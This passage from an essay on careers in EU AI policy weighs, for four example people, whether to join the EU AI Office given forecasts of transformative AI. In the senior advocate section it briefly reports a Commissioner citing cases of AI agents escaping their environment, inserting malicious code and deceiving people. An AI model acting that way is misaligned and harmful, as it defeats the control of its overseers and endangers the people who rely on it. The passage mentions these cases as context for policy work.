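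Her experience is close to what the office wants. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), an advertisement for a legal officer there, required a law degree and two or three years' work on EU digital, competition or product-safety law, including practical experience of investigations or compliance checks. She already knows how to word a question so that a company can't avoid it and how to build a case that holds up in court. The advertisement also required knowledge of the AI Act, which she would have to learn. She wouldn't have to judge a model's test results alone, because legal officers work in teams with technical specialists.

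The main drawback of the new jobs is limited job security. They start with one-year contracts and can last no more than six years, and the legal officer job has a nine-month probation. If she is a permanent official, she would do better to seek an internal transfer. She could also keep her present job and ask for the ChatGPT file.

Her break-even point is only 25%, so a modest change in her forecast could justify the move. Someone who held Ord's view in March and raised her probability from 20% to 30% because of METR's November assessment would have crossed it. She also needs an opportunity to move. Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its August questions to developers "Simple request for information". But if the office opens a formal investigation of a developer, it will need people who have run one before, and that would be a good time for her to move. If her own platform case is three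 months from a decision, she should probably finish it first, since a successor might need that long just to read the file.

#### The law student

Suppose she will complete a bachelor's degree in the summer of 2027 and could add a one-year master's. For the legal officer's job, the Commission required three years' experience with a bachelor's degree or two with a master's, so she would qualify in the summer of 2030 with or without the master's. The chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then is 86% on Ord's forecast and about 44% on the shorter one.

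That is a large discount, but dropping out wouldn't get her there sooner. Even the AI Office's paralegal jobs require a diploma and two years' relevant experience. The experience can come before the diploma, so part-time work during her studies could count. Her realistic alternative is to take the same degree but spend her summers on a placement at a regulator, in a research job on the AI Act, or helping an advocacy group answer a Commission consultation. Each of these does some good early, the factor that raised the break-even point from 62% to 80% in the student's example.

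Her legal training, languages and contacts would transfer to almost any regulatory job. A commenter on *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* (2025) suspects that a degree may become a more valuable signal as AI improves, because employers will find it harder to distinguish applicants using test tasks. That is speculation, and a degree could instead lose value if employers stop hiring junior lawyers. *College life with short AGI timelines* gives a more practical reason to finish the degree. Its author, an international student, came to see passing even the compulsory classes as useful because life would have been much harder without a degree.

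A frightening new forecast shouldn't be enough to make her leave her degree, unless it raises her estimate above 80%. A job offer might be enough if it gave her responsibility that she would otherwise have to wait years for. In that case, she should ask for a leave of absence, which would greatly reduce what she loses if AI arrives late. If junior legal jobs start to disappear, she should change what she studies before she considers giving up the degree.

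#### The machine-learning engineer

He builds recommendation software at a European company and is thinking of joining the AI Office. He should compare that job with the other safety jobs he could get, such as one at an AI company or an independent evaluator. Comparing it with his present job makes the decision look too easy, since almost any work on AI safety would do more for the transition than his present job does.

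The AI Office was looking for people who could test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft or break through a model's safeguards. Few applicants can do these things, so he might add a lot to a unit that had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. An AI company might find it easier to replace him, but its safety team would have access to unreleased models, which matter most if AI arrives early and which the AI Act may not cover. So in the table, the company has the advantage if AI arrives early, and the AI Office has it if AI arrives late.

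The office pays much less than the industry. *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024), an anonymous guide written before the office began hiring, put the pay at about $3,000 after tax. He must be an EU citizen, know two EU languages, pass the EU's selection tests and meet its conflict-of-interest rules, which may be a problem if he owns shares in an AI developer. The July call closed on 8 September. If he didn't apply, he must wait for another vacancy, though he can take the tests in the meantime.

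His skills in building and testing models would transfer directly. He would learn how investigations work, and according to the same guide, organisations outside the EU institutions value people who have worked inside them. A one-year contract therefore works quite well as a trial. If he can't afford the lower salary, he could stay where he is and donate. Todd mentions that METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. More money would help METR hire people and buy computing power, but it couldn't replace an engineer if too few people can do the work.

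He should move only when he has a firm offer that specifies his role. The Commission made the 40 jobs subject to its 2027 budget and didn't promise applicants a particular role, so he needs to know whether he would be testing models or managing documents. If the office is still relying on developers' own test results a year after he joins, rather than using its power to examine models itself, he has good reason to try a company or an independent evaluator.

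#### The senior advocate

She runs a European consumer organisation and has worked on digital law for twenty years, and commissioners return her calls. She spends most of her week on the Digital Fairness Act, which won't apply for several years. She already has more influence than further training could give her, so under Todd's advice she is established enough to focus on the scenario in which timelines are short.

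Resigning would be a mistake, because much of her access comes with her job. She would do better to stay and change what she asks for. The gain in the table is large because her deputy could take over most of the work on the Digital Fairness Act, but very few people could get a commissioner's attention for a rule on unreleased models. If she doesn't have such access, or if another advocate is already making the same request, the gain might be 3 units instead of 18, and her break-even point would rise from 18% to 57%.

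Her knowledge of the legislative process and officials' trust in her would transfer, but her reputation for being right about consumer law might not, so she would need technical researchers to check her proposals. She doesn't need to persuade the Commission that there is a problem. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, has publicly cited cases of AI agents escaping their environment, inserting malicious code and deceiving people. An official in that position may still lack a specific legal text that Parliament could pass.

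She can have that text drafted now with a few weeks' work and call in her political favours when there is an opening, such as a serious incident or a Commission proposal to amend the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus passed in about seven months, so an advocate who began drafting after the next such bill appeared could easily be too late. She should also avoid staking her credibility on a particular year. If her forecast is wrong, she may not get a meeting in 2029, when she could need it more.
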